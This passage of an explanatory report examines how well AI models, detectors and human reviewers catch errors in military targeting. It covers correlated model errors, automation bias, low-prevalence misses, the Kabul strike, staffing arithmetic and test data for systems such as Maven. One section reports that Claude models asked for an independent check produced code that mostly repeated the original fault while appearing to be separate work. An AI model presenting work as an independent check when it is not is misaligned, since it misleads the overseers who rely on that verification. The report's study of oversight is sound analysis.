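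A model also tends to overrate answers from models that make similar errors. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' free-text answers were correct, without showing them the right answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects real quality, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family passed 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% right against 41%.

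Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than that model and understated the accuracy of more accurate ones. A weak reviewer can therefore both pass errors it shares and reject correct answers to questions it would have got wrong.

Work from 2026 mostly supports the same conclusion. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. A surprising event also makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even when the models have no flaw.

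*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison slightly understates the value of voting, because users seldom know beforehand which model will be best at a new task.

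As in the beta-factor model, a common cause of error limits what more models can add to a vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents this with a hidden score for each model, made up of a factor *U* that all the models share and noise of the model's own. In the simplest version, model *j* has the score √ρ·*U* + √(1 − ρ)·ξ*ⱼ*, where *U* and the noise ξ*ⱼ* follow standard normal distributions, and the model errs if its score falls below a threshold. If each model errs with probability *p* below one half, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

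Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ)

as the number of models grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, which differs from the correlation between the errors themselves. If each model errs on 20% of cases and ρ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of models would still be wrong on about 12% of cases. If ρ is 0.8, they would be wrong on about 17%.

### How much detectors gain from voting

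Nagao and Machida measured the overlap between object detectors' errors in a driving simulator, which records the true position of every object. They ran five detectors on 2,000 images. For each image they worked out the share of objects, including falsely reported ones, that every detector got wrong. One detector was wrong on about 19%, two different detectors were both wrong on about 10%, and all five were wrong on 4.4%. No voting rule can correct an error that every detector makes. If their errors were independent, five detectors that were each wrong on a fifth of the objects would all be wrong on only about 0.03%.

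The researchers also ran a single detector on views from five cameras mounted up to 60 centimetres either side of the car's centre. For about 10% of objects, the detector was wrong in all five views, so adding four views removed about as many shared errors as adding one model.

Detectors with similar designs were most often wrong on the same objects. Pairs from the YOLO family, a popular line of fast detectors, were both wrong on about 15% of objects, while FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, were both wrong on only 7%. But adding SSD to FCOS lowered mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. FCOS alone scored 0.570, and the pair scored 0.551 when a detection by either was enough and 0.445 when both had to agree. SSD was much less accurate than FCOS, and neither rule separated its reliable detections from its unreliable ones.

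Choosing partners for their accuracy as well as their differences helped only slightly. The best pair scored 0.591, compared with 0.588 for RetinaNet, the best single detector. Four different detectors reached 0.609 under consensus voting. These figures come from simulated traffic, and an enemy's decoys could well increase the overlap in the detectors' errors.

Image models also err more alike than people do, according to *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares sixteen standard image classifiers with human observers. Generative models may make different errors. Standard classifiers learn to assign labels to images, whereas generative models learn to produce images and can classify a picture by finding the label that fits it best. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) finds that on pictures with conflicting visual cues, standard models make errors similar to each other's,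 while generative models err more like people. A generative model could therefore be a useful check on a standard detector. It may add less to a human reviewer's check, because a decoy that fools the person is more likely to fool the model too.

### Why the errors overlap

Many language models learn from the same public websites, so they pick up the same false claims and misleading associations. Military images are scarcer, so developers may train several detectors on one labelled collection, which exposes them all to the same labelling mistakes.

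Developers also build new models from old ones. When two of Meta's Llama models both missed a question on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. One of them also reads images, and Kim and colleagues think the overlap is consistent with that model being based on the related text-only model. Military chatbots could share errors in the same way if, as the former official told CNN, they are mostly repackaged commercial tools.

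Two checks can also go wrong together because they receive the same faulty input. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes two programs that compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit. Each program counted the objects that one catalogue recorded as having returned to Earth and the other didn't. One program read the source files, and the other queried a database that a script had created from them. Both counted 932, but the best later count was 220.

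Both programs used the same list of status codes for objects no longer in orbit, and treated every other code as "still in orbit". One catalogue ended its record of the Gemini 8 spacecraft when it docked with another vehicle, so the programs counted Gemini 8 as still in orbit. The other catalogue recorded its landing, and both records were accurate. People wrote these programs, but AI models that share an input file can have the same problem.

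Sometimes models make the same errors because they answer a different question from the one in the test. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) has models guess how strongly each of several variables predicts an outcome. The errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and a Gemini 3 model had a correlation of 0.96, though over only 34 numbers. On the real datasets, part of this correlation came from confusing a variable's overall association with its effect when the other variables are held constant. Similarly, two models asked whether a building is military might both answer whether it stands in a military compound.

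Mistakes in the answer key can make models look more alike than they are, because every model that answers an affected question correctly appears to make the same error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests this on rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having wrong answers in the key, but removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

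### Why asking again adds little

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* finds that this random variation was almost uncorrelated across repeated answers, so averaging the answers removes it but leaves the model's average error on each question. These average errors had a correlation of 0.83 between different models, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values.

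Suppose a depot holds 100 vehicles and a model's estimates average 130, with a standard deviation of 20. The typical (root-mean-square) error of one estimate is √(30² + 20²), or about 36 vehicles. Ten estimates will look reassuringly consistent, but averaging them reduces the error only to about 31, and no number of repetitions brings it below 30.

Using different models helps only if their average errors differ. On one of the question sets, averaging across 15 models left the bias unchanged, although independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of almost four. Models from the same family were no more alike on that set than models from different families, so a brand name is a poor guide to diversity, although Kim and colleagues did find more similarity within families. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) reviews similar findings, including evidence that polling models can strengthen a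 shared misconception, and argues that designers have to measure diversity.

Rewording the request may make just as little difference. Rovai showed three Claude models the faulty code for the satellite count and asked them to write a second program to calculate the same figure. Of the five versions of the request, some asked for an independent check, some forbade reusing the original code, and some included the catalogue's definitions of the status codes. Of 75 programs, 72 returned the wrong figure of 932, including 29 of the 30 whose prompts contained the definitions. Only one of the 75 would have exposed the fault.

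Some of the programs looked like separate work, with new names and comments that cited the documentation. The experiment covered one task and one developer's models, and the models had no access to the catalogue files, so it doesn't give a general failure rate. But it does show that the word "independent" in a prompt is poor evidence that the check is independent.

### What agreement and disagreement can show

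Disagreement between models gives a person a reason to review the case. Models that learned from different examples may guess differently when an image is unlike anything in their training data. They may also disagree because the image is blurred or the question is vague.

A majority vote discards the warning that disagreement between models provides. In the Colombian test, the majority was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6%, so at least one model had the right answer in about nine out of ten of the majority's errors. Sending disputed questions to a person would preserve the warning, but with 15 models the person might have to review many questions that the majority had answered correctly.

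The value of agreement between two models depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each model mislabels 100 of 1,000 buildings, and that 50 of those buildings are the same. If the models give the same wrong label to 60% of the 50, as on Helm, they disagree about 120 buildings. If a person resolves all 120 correctly, 30 errors remain among the 880 agreed labels, an error rate of 3.4%, compared with 10% for either model alone.

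If the models' errors were independent and each error were equally likely to be any of three wrong labels, the models would disagree about 187 buildings and share only about three undetected errors. The similar pair looks more reliable because it disagrees less, but it leaves about nine times as many errors undetected. Agreement can't prove that a label is right, and fewer disagreements may only mean that the models have become more alike.

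### What the reviewer gets to see

A reviewing model that receives only a finished report can catch contradictions, bad arithmetic and claims that conflict with general knowledge. It can't tell if the report misstates a document the model has never seen, such as the intelligence on the Chinese ship's cargo.

| Error | Reviewer sees only the report | Reviewer also opens the report's sources | Reviewer also fetches newer or outside evidence |
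|---|---|---|---|
| The report contradicts itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The report misstates a source | Only if the claim looks implausible | Yes | Yes |
| The report omits a contrary source | No | Only if the reviewer can search the whole file | More likely |
| The source is out of date | Only if the report includes its date | Perhaps, from the date | Yes, if the change is visible or on record |
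| The source is forged or mistaken | No | Only if the sources conflict | Yes, if separate evidence exists |
| Both models misunderstand the evidence | Rarely | Rarely | Only if the new evidence is harder to misread |

A reviewer with access to the original evidence can still misunderstand it. After discovering the error in the satellite count, Rovai read the catalogue's documentation and corrected the figure to 261. This was also wrong, because the correction treated exploded and collided objects as destroyed, though the catalogue listed later histories for most of them. Those histories were in a file that the program had never opened, but the catalogue's index page listed it beside the others.

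Rovai had also built three automated checks after the first error. Two of them didn't flag the second. The third listed the suspicious cases in a table, but Rovai read the table as confirmation of the new figure. A reviewing model could make the same mistake if its input includes the expected answer. One precaution is to have it record what the new image shows before it receives the first model's label.

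The reviewer's findings also need a provenance record, because an outside source that merely copies the old database could otherwise pass for new evidence.

Maven's new function is described as re-reviewing the "underlying intelligence", which suggests that it at least opens the sources behind a target. Nobody has said publicly whether it also fetches newer images or searches public records. A function that only checked linked files for contradictions might have missed the analyst's 2019 note about Minab.

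## How well do human reviewers catch AI errors?

Knowing the expected answer can mislead a human reviewer as easily as a reviewing model. An analyst who opens a file headed "barracks, 92% confidence" reads a conclusion before looking at the building. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject the output despite good evidence that the machine is reliable.

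### What makes a human check independent

A human check adds most when the reviewer forms a judgement before seeing the machine's answer, has evidence that the machine didn't use, has time to study it, and can stop the process. Reviewers who rely on the same file as the machine will repeat any error in it, as happened at Minab. If they don't have enough time, they must rely mostly on the machine's label, and if they don't have authority, they may find the error but be unable to stop the strike.

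In a blind second reading, the reviewer gets the image without the AI's label and writes down what it shows, and someone then compares the two answers. More commonly, the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation on a screen and approves or rejects it.

Suppose software labels 1,000 buildings and gets 50 wrong. A blind reader who errs on 10% of buildings, independently of the software, correctly identifies 45 of those 50, so at most five wrong labels go undetected. The reader also disputes 95 correct labels, so a third person has to settle about 140 disagreements. A reviewer who only approves or rejects the software's labels, and accepts half of the wrong ones, misses 25. This kind of review is quicker and causes fewer disputes, so a busy staff will prefer it.

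Reviewers can also record their own answer before seeing the machine's. They still benefit if the software detected something they missed, and the record preserves any initial disagreement even if they later change their minds.

The same choice arises in legal review. Military Times reports that the language model Claude also drafts a legal justification for each strike in Maven. A lawyer who starts from that draft is approving a displayed recommendation, while one who writes down the grounds for the strike before opening the draft is closer to a blind reader. Both still depend on the facts in the target file.

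### Do two people resist automation bias better than one?

Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA, studied automation bias with a simple flight simulator. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students had to track a moving target, watch gauges and respond as they passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

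The aid did not flag six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.4 of those six on average, while students without it missed only 0.2. The aid also gave six false instructions, and the students followed 3.9 of them on average. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. So an AI can improve a team's average performance while causing errors that the team would have avoided without it.

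A second experiment, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone. In each pair, one person flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs did no better than the people working alone. On average, participants missed 1.9 of the six events that the aid didn't announce and followed 3.3 of its six false instructions.

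The experiment also tested some simple remedies. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference, and telling participants in training that they must verify instructions had no significant effect. Explaining the errors people typically make with automation reduced the number of false instructions that participants followed from 3.8 to 2.6, but it did not reduce missed events. Even this group followed more than two in five of the false instructions, although an accurate instrument on the same screen showed that each one was wrong. An order to verify targets may therefore have little effect unless the procedure makes reviewers look at the evidence.

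Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tests whether people relax when they know somebody else is watching the same automation. Participants monitored and cross-checked an automated process either alone or with a partner. Those who expected only the team's result to count made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. This is the shirking that Sagan warned about. The second person in each pair was busy and shared a screen with the first, so the experiment didn't test separate judgements.

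Even when the two partners' detections were combined, these teams did no better than one person working alone. Shirking alone may not explain this. If a person working alone found 80% of failures (a hypothetical rate), each partner would find 60%, and together they would find 84% if their misses were independent. The lack of a gain suggests that partners tended to miss the same failures, although a gain that small could easily go undetected in an experiment.

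Partners who expected feedback on their individual performance each checked about as well as a person working alone, and their teams did better than one person. A targeting staff could copy this by recording each reviewer's decision separately and scoring it later. Scoring requires ground truth, which is scarce, so the staff would need some test cases with known answers.

### When errors are rare

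Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors when the AI rarely makes them. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people searching images for a target become much less accurate when it seldom appears. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most one image in ten. It also cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

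The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

If target reviewers behaved like these players, better software would help less than expected. With 20 wrong entries in a list of 1,000, reviewers would catch 92% of them. With only one wrong entry, they would miss it 73% of the time. The software would make one-twentieth as many errors, but the average number that survive review would fall by only about half, from 1.6 to 0.73.

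A similar effect appears in research on automation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that when the items people search for are rare, they typically make fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct detections. This suggests that they demand stronger evidence and stop searching sooner. In the experiments reported in Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), many misses were hasty responses, and people missed far fewer items when they could correct their last answer. A reviewing tool should therefore make it easy to withdraw an approval. But forcing people to respond more slowly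 did not help in later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues.

Adding a second searcher has had mixed results. It didn't help in Wolfe's later experiments, where two people searched together. But *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory mammogram task in which having two observers for each case significantly reduced misses. It also describes a study in which observers missed fewer rare targets when they each looked for different kinds of target. Two target reviewers might likewise do better if one checked only for signs of civilians while the other confirmed the military identification.

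The only remedy that worked in Wolfe's later experiments was to insert short bursts of trials in which targets were common and observers received feedback. A targeting staff could do something similar by planting known errors in practice lists and then telling reviewers which ones they missed. Planting errors in a live list would be dangerous because someone would have to be certain of removing every one before a strike. The remedy also increased false alarms in the experiments. In targeting, a false alarm means that a reviewer rejects a valid target, which is a serious mistake but one that further checking can often reverse.

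### Aircraft identification with AI advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task closer to a military one, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants saw ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft for seven or ten seconds each and recorded an answer for each one. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

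People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was right about half the time, so it must have contradicted the first answer in about half of the rounds. If people seldom changed an answer that the advice supported, they changed nearly half of the answers it contradicted. Reviewers who form a judgement first may therefore still abandon it when the advice contradicts it. A third person with access to both answers could decide the cases where they differ.

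People least familiar with AI had a 19% probability of switching after AI advice, compared with 29% for those moderately familiar with it and 22% for those most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among novices, overconfidence among people with a little knowledge, and better-judged trust among those with more.

The study's main measure counts any change of answer, whether it corrects a mistake or introduces one. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5, so it was reasonable for them to follow advice from an algorithm that "has undergone extensive testing". A trained imagery analyst has more reason to resist such advice.

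Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets showed less automation bias and were better at judging how much to trust the algorithm. The researchers think military education may be the reason but say they can't prove it. Timing may also explain the difference, because the cadets took the survey at least two years after the public did, when people had much more experience with AI. The cadets were volunteers, 45% of those invited, and had not yet worked as targeting officers.

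Evidence from other fields also suggests that experts are better at catching AI errors than students or paid online participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews experiments on people who receive AI recommendations. The four experiments that found no automation bias all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Other studies of experts on realistic tasks did find a bias, but it was much weaker than in the remaining studies. The survey suggests that many participants in those remaining studies had little incentive to check the recommendations properly.

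These laboratory figures are therefore poor estimates of how often a working analyst would approve a bad target. Training and the knowledge that lives are at stake should make analysts more careful. But Skitka's participants could find the right answer on an accurate gauge, whereas an analyst may have only a blurred image and an old database entry. The participants also weren't under pressure from a commander waiting for a target list. The experiments still give good reason to expect automation bias in targeting and to test remedies for it.

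Too much distrust of machines can also kill people. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Training people simply to distrust machines would therefore be a mistake.

### The Kabul strike of August 2021

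On 29 August 2021, a US missile in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and US forces had intelligence that the Islamic State would use a white Toyota Corolla in another attack. Drones followed Ahmadi's white Corolla for about eight hours. Observers with live video mistook his stops and the water containers he loaded for preparations for a bombing. No public account attributes the error to AI.

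Adding more observers did little good because they all worked from the same hypothesis. An aid worker and a bomber might both collect colleagues, visit an office and load heavy containers, so each of these actions was weak evidence. Someone who already suspects an attack can easily overrate it. If observers treat each of ten ambiguous actions as twice as likely from a bomber, they multiply the odds of an attack by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If the actions are in fact equally likely from an aid worker, the odds should not change at all. (These ratios are invented.)

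The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021. He found no violation of the law of war and blamed errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. He also found that the video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, but he said an observer would easily miss this in real time. An observer whose only task was to look for civilians would have had a better chance of noticing the child.

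To counter confirmation bias, Said recommended several steps, including adding a red team to the strike cell, the group that runs such an operation, to challenge the assumption that the target was hostile. In Kabul, the red team could have asked what an innocent driver would do differently, and whether anyone had identified the buildings he visited, one of which was his employer's office.

A red team brings more diverse hypotheses but not necessarily new evidence. If its members see only the same video and intelligence about a white Corolla, they can show that the case is weak but may not be able to show that it is wrong. They would also need authority to delay a strike when others believe an attack is minutes away. That belief made the Kabul decision hard, because waiting would have been deadly if the car had contained a bomb, a dilemma that seldom arises with fixed buildings.

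### The time needed to review 1,000 targets

Thirty minutes of review for each of 1,000 targets takes 500 staff-hours. Finishing the list in a day would take 42 reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift without a break. The table gives the arithmetic for other numbers of staff.

| Reviewers | Staff-hours in the day | Time per target if they review all 1,000 | Targets they can review for 30 minutes each |
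|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 43 seconds | 24 |
| 10 | 120 | 7 minutes | 240 |
| 20 | 240 | 14 minutes | 480 |
| 42 | 504 | 30 minutes | All 1,000 |
| 84 | 1,008 | 60 minutes | All 1,000, twice |

The first two rows match the size of Centcom's civilian harm team after and before the cuts, respectively. A 43-second review is little more than a glance. It is close to the review times journalists have reported for Israel's Lavender system, though those times are disputed. Two separate blind readings would take 84 people, plus more to settle disagreements.

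A staff of 20 has to choose between reviewing every target quickly and reviewing fewer than half of them thoroughly. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten targets are wrong and that a reviewer finds 40% of errors in 14 minutes and 70% in 30 minutes. A quick review of the whole list finds four of the ten errors, while a thorough review of 480 targets chosen at random finds between three and four. But if the staff instead choose 480 targets with old intelligence or homes nearby, and these contain eight of the ten errors, a thorough review finds between five and six.

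Sorting helps only if the dates in the file are reliable. If someone renewed an entry without looking at the site, the entry seems recent and the target gets less attention. Whatever the method, the commander should know which targets nobody has reviewed, because a list that mixes them with reviewed targets makes them all look equally safe.

Starting earlier is better still. Three people could finish 500 hours of review in about five weeks, then use the last day before the strike to check whether anything had changed. Early review works for buildings but not for a mobile launcher that appears an hour before the strike. When the attacker sets the date, as the United States did in February 2026, a commander who lacks reviewers can also strike fewer targets on the first day.

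### When approval amounts to control

AI could ease the time problem by taking over routine work, such as copying coordinates between systems. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which about 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If a tenth of the staff saved worked on verification, about 200 people could give each of 1,000 targets more than two hours of review in a day. They could do harder checks, such as comparing old and new images, searching public records and looking for civilians.

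The comparison covers how efficiently targets are selected and includes no error rate. It also doesn't show how the saved hours were used. A command can use them for verification, but it can also choose more targets or cut staff. In 2026 the extra capacity evidently did not go to Centcom's civilian harm team, whose members were best placed to notice a school.

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The notice for that day's House hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. AI software can give people more time to check,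 but a person who must approve a recommendation in seconds has little control over whether it is right.

Officials often answer this concern by pointing to accountability. Military Times reported that Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Centcom, said a commander, not a machine or a software engineer, will ultimately bear responsibility. This gives commanders a reason to insist on good checks, but a commander who is fully responsible for a strike may still have had no practical way to discover that the target was a school.

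Current policy leaves much about human review open. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that a memorandum by President Trump calls for "rigorous oversight" of military AI without specifying who should conduct it or what it should involve. In July 2026 three members of the House introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of autonomous weapons. Because of the "or", approval alone might be enough.

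The bill would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This rule is more useful because it requires evidence as well as a signature. But the outdated database entry for the school in Minab might have counted as a non-AI source, because people had written it. To catch that kind of error, the rule would have to require recent evidence that the AI had not already used.

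## What do tests with known truth show, and what can they not show?

When reviewers can check only some of an AI system's outputs, they need to know where the system tends to fail. Tests on cases with known truth can reveal this, but the error rates they measure apply to the test conditions, which may differ greatly from those of a war.

### How testers obtain the truth

On an instrumented range, satellite-navigation recorders on the vehicles let testers compare each detection with a logged position. In an exercise, soldiers move and hide real equipment while other soldiers operate the system. An exercise also tests the operators, but each trial takes more time and money, so testers run fewer trials.

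The US Air Force has long used both kinds of test to approve equipment. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter on the Department of the Air Force, describes developmental tests, which check a product against its technical specification, and operational tests, in which representative personnel use it in conditions as close to combat as possible. This sequence suits an aircraft whose design changes slowly, but an AI model needs retraining when conditions change, and each retraining produces an untested model. The National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI.

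Tests on image sets with reference labels are the easiest to run. Once people have labelled the pictures, a computer can run thousands of trials in minutes and repeat them for every new version of the model. The weakness is that the labels are usually someone's interpretation of the same pictures.

### The search for Chinese missile sites

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-documented public test of this kind. The researchers, at the University of Missouri, began with a public list of missile sites around the world. An analyst checked each entry against a satellite image and confirmed or corrected it, and a more experienced analyst then reviewed the result. The researchers call this judgement "necessarily subjective", because missiles move between sites and a single image often can't show whether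 a site is active. Their label therefore means that a place looks like a missile site, whether or not it holds missiles. They also excluded 361 of the 2,570 sites because they were too large for the network's image window, so the published scores apply only to smaller sites.

The main test covered about 94,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. Three students with some experience of satellite imagery searched the area by eye, while four novices and two more experienced people reviewed candidates that a neural network had picked out.

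| Searchers | Real sites found | Precision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three students, unaided | 85% | 95% | 60 hours |
| Four novices, with the network | 86% | 95% | 42 minutes |
| Two experienced people, with the network | 94% | 100% | 43 minutes |

Merchant (2023), in *Congress to the intel community*, gives a simpler version of this result, citing a book by the Stanford professor Amy Zegart. In that version, humans and a computer each identified 90% of the sites, and the computer needed only 42 minutes. The original study compared people working with software and people working without it. Its 90% figure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and 42 minutes is the time the novices spent reviewing the network's candidates. The network's own processing took about 13 hours.

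The network alone would have done badly, because only 15 of its 2,079 candidates were real. The published rates imply that about 99% of its flags were correct on the researchers' test images, one in five of which showed a missile site. In the search area, fewer than 1% were correct, even though the researchers had set a much stricter cut-off. The network still rejected more than 99.9% of the 19.7 million overlapping images it examined, but very few of those images showed a missile site. A follow-up paper, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020), combined separate detections of a site's components.

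The novices spent little more than a second on each candidate and still rejected almost all the false ones. They could do this because a missile site usually has a distinctive ring of launch pads. Their speed is poor evidence that people can review other targets as quickly, since a school and a barracks may look similar from above.

All six reviewers missed one site because it never reached them. The network had detected it with 99.999% confidence, but the next program in the chain discarded it as an isolated detection. A test of the network alone would have counted this site as a success, so testers also need to check the whole chain.

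The search also showed that the reference list of 14 sites in the area was incomplete. All three students found the same two additional sites, which the researchers accepted as real. Scoring the best student against the original list would have counted these two correct finds as false alarms and lowered that student's precision from 100% to 87%.

Marcum and colleagues were "extremely confident" that there were 16 sites in total, because the reviewers who used the network found no others. That inference is reasonable, but the searchers could have shared a blind spot, since all but one had received the same briefing and the other had written it. The total is also small, so a searcher who finds 15 of the 16 sites (94%) could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 70% to almost 100%.

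### Published figures for Maven and an Air Force experiment

Much less is public about the software that US forces use. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its rate falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. It attributes the below-30% figure to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) attribute the 60% and 84% figures to evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and write that no newer figures are public. The figures are therefore at least two years old, and Maven may have improved a lot since.

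The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. Neither article defines accuracy, which could mean the share of objects that Maven found or the share of its labels that were right. Neither gives the number of images. If there were only 100 images, chance alone could move the 60% up or down by about ten points.

The two scores also do not show how well the analysts and Maven would do together. Assuming both scores are shares of objects found, together they would find 84% if Maven found nothing the analysts missed, 94% if their misses were independent, and 100% if they never missed the same object.

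Accounts of Maven's earlier history suggest that its accuracy varied widely. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that models had a 70% success rate in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The software also performed poorly on Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Long after its introduction in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, it would produce nearly 900,000 incorrect detections over the area that the Missouri network searched, although Maven looks for many more kinds of object than that network did.

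A system with a poor average can still find things that people miss. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of the book, that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, but that during one live raid it found someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. Such stories show what the software can add, but not how often, because people remember successes better than the many detections that nobody needed.

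In a more extreme example from the Air Force, Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One in 2021 that an experimental targeting program was right only about 25% of the time in real conditions, although it reported 90% confidence. He blamed the training data, because the program had learned from images taken at an oblique angle and then received near-vertical ones from another sensor. His remarks are the first public source for the figures. They describe one experiment, so they don't show how Air Force AI performs in general.

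For written answers, Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a set of tests on which leading language models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. HalluLens dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. The questions also test what a model remembers, whereas an analyst's chatbot may have access to the source documents. A useful test for intelligence work would be to give the model a file of documents and count the sentences in its report that misstate them.

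### Why scores fail to carry over

Tests usually overstate how well a system will perform in the real world, because most test sets come from the same places, sensors and seasons as the training images. Kroll and Berzins (2022) argue in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that real-world performance is necessarily lower than test performance, because any data set covers only part of the world. That claim is too strong, since a test that consists mostly of hard cases can understate performance.

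An enemy can make the difference larger. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thought it worked better in large offensives against unhidden targets. A score on uncamouflaged vehicles would be a reasonable guide to performance in those offensives, but a poor guide to performance against camouflaged targets.

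Developers can retrain a model for new conditions if they have the data. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how US staff gathered satellite images after Russia invaded Ukraine and had companies retrain the software overnight on images of tank columns. This made the software more useful, but earlier test results then applied to a model no longer in use. Sometimes nobody has kept the data. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven's developers wanted to build a model to find submarines but found that the hard drives on the Navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission.

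A model can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. In the 1990s, US researchers collected radar images of tanks, armoured personnel carriers and other vehicles in a set called MSTAR, which became a standard test. Marcum and colleagues cite one program that identified 96% of the MSTAR vehicles correctly. But each type of vehicle had been imaged at its own spot, and the same patches of ground appear in both the training and the test images. Other researchers later found that a program could often identify the vehicle from the ground around it. This shortcut raises the score on MSTAR but fails when the vehicle is on different ground.

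Accurate labels don't protect a test from shortcuts, even in MSTAR, where the labels are about as reliable as labels can be because the collectors knew exactly which vehicle stood where. Testers can look for shortcuts by erasing the vehicle from each image to see whether the program still names it, or by placing the vehicle on different ground. The Missouri team took a simpler precaution. It chose images without missile sites from places five kilometres from real missile sites, where the landscape was likely to be similar.

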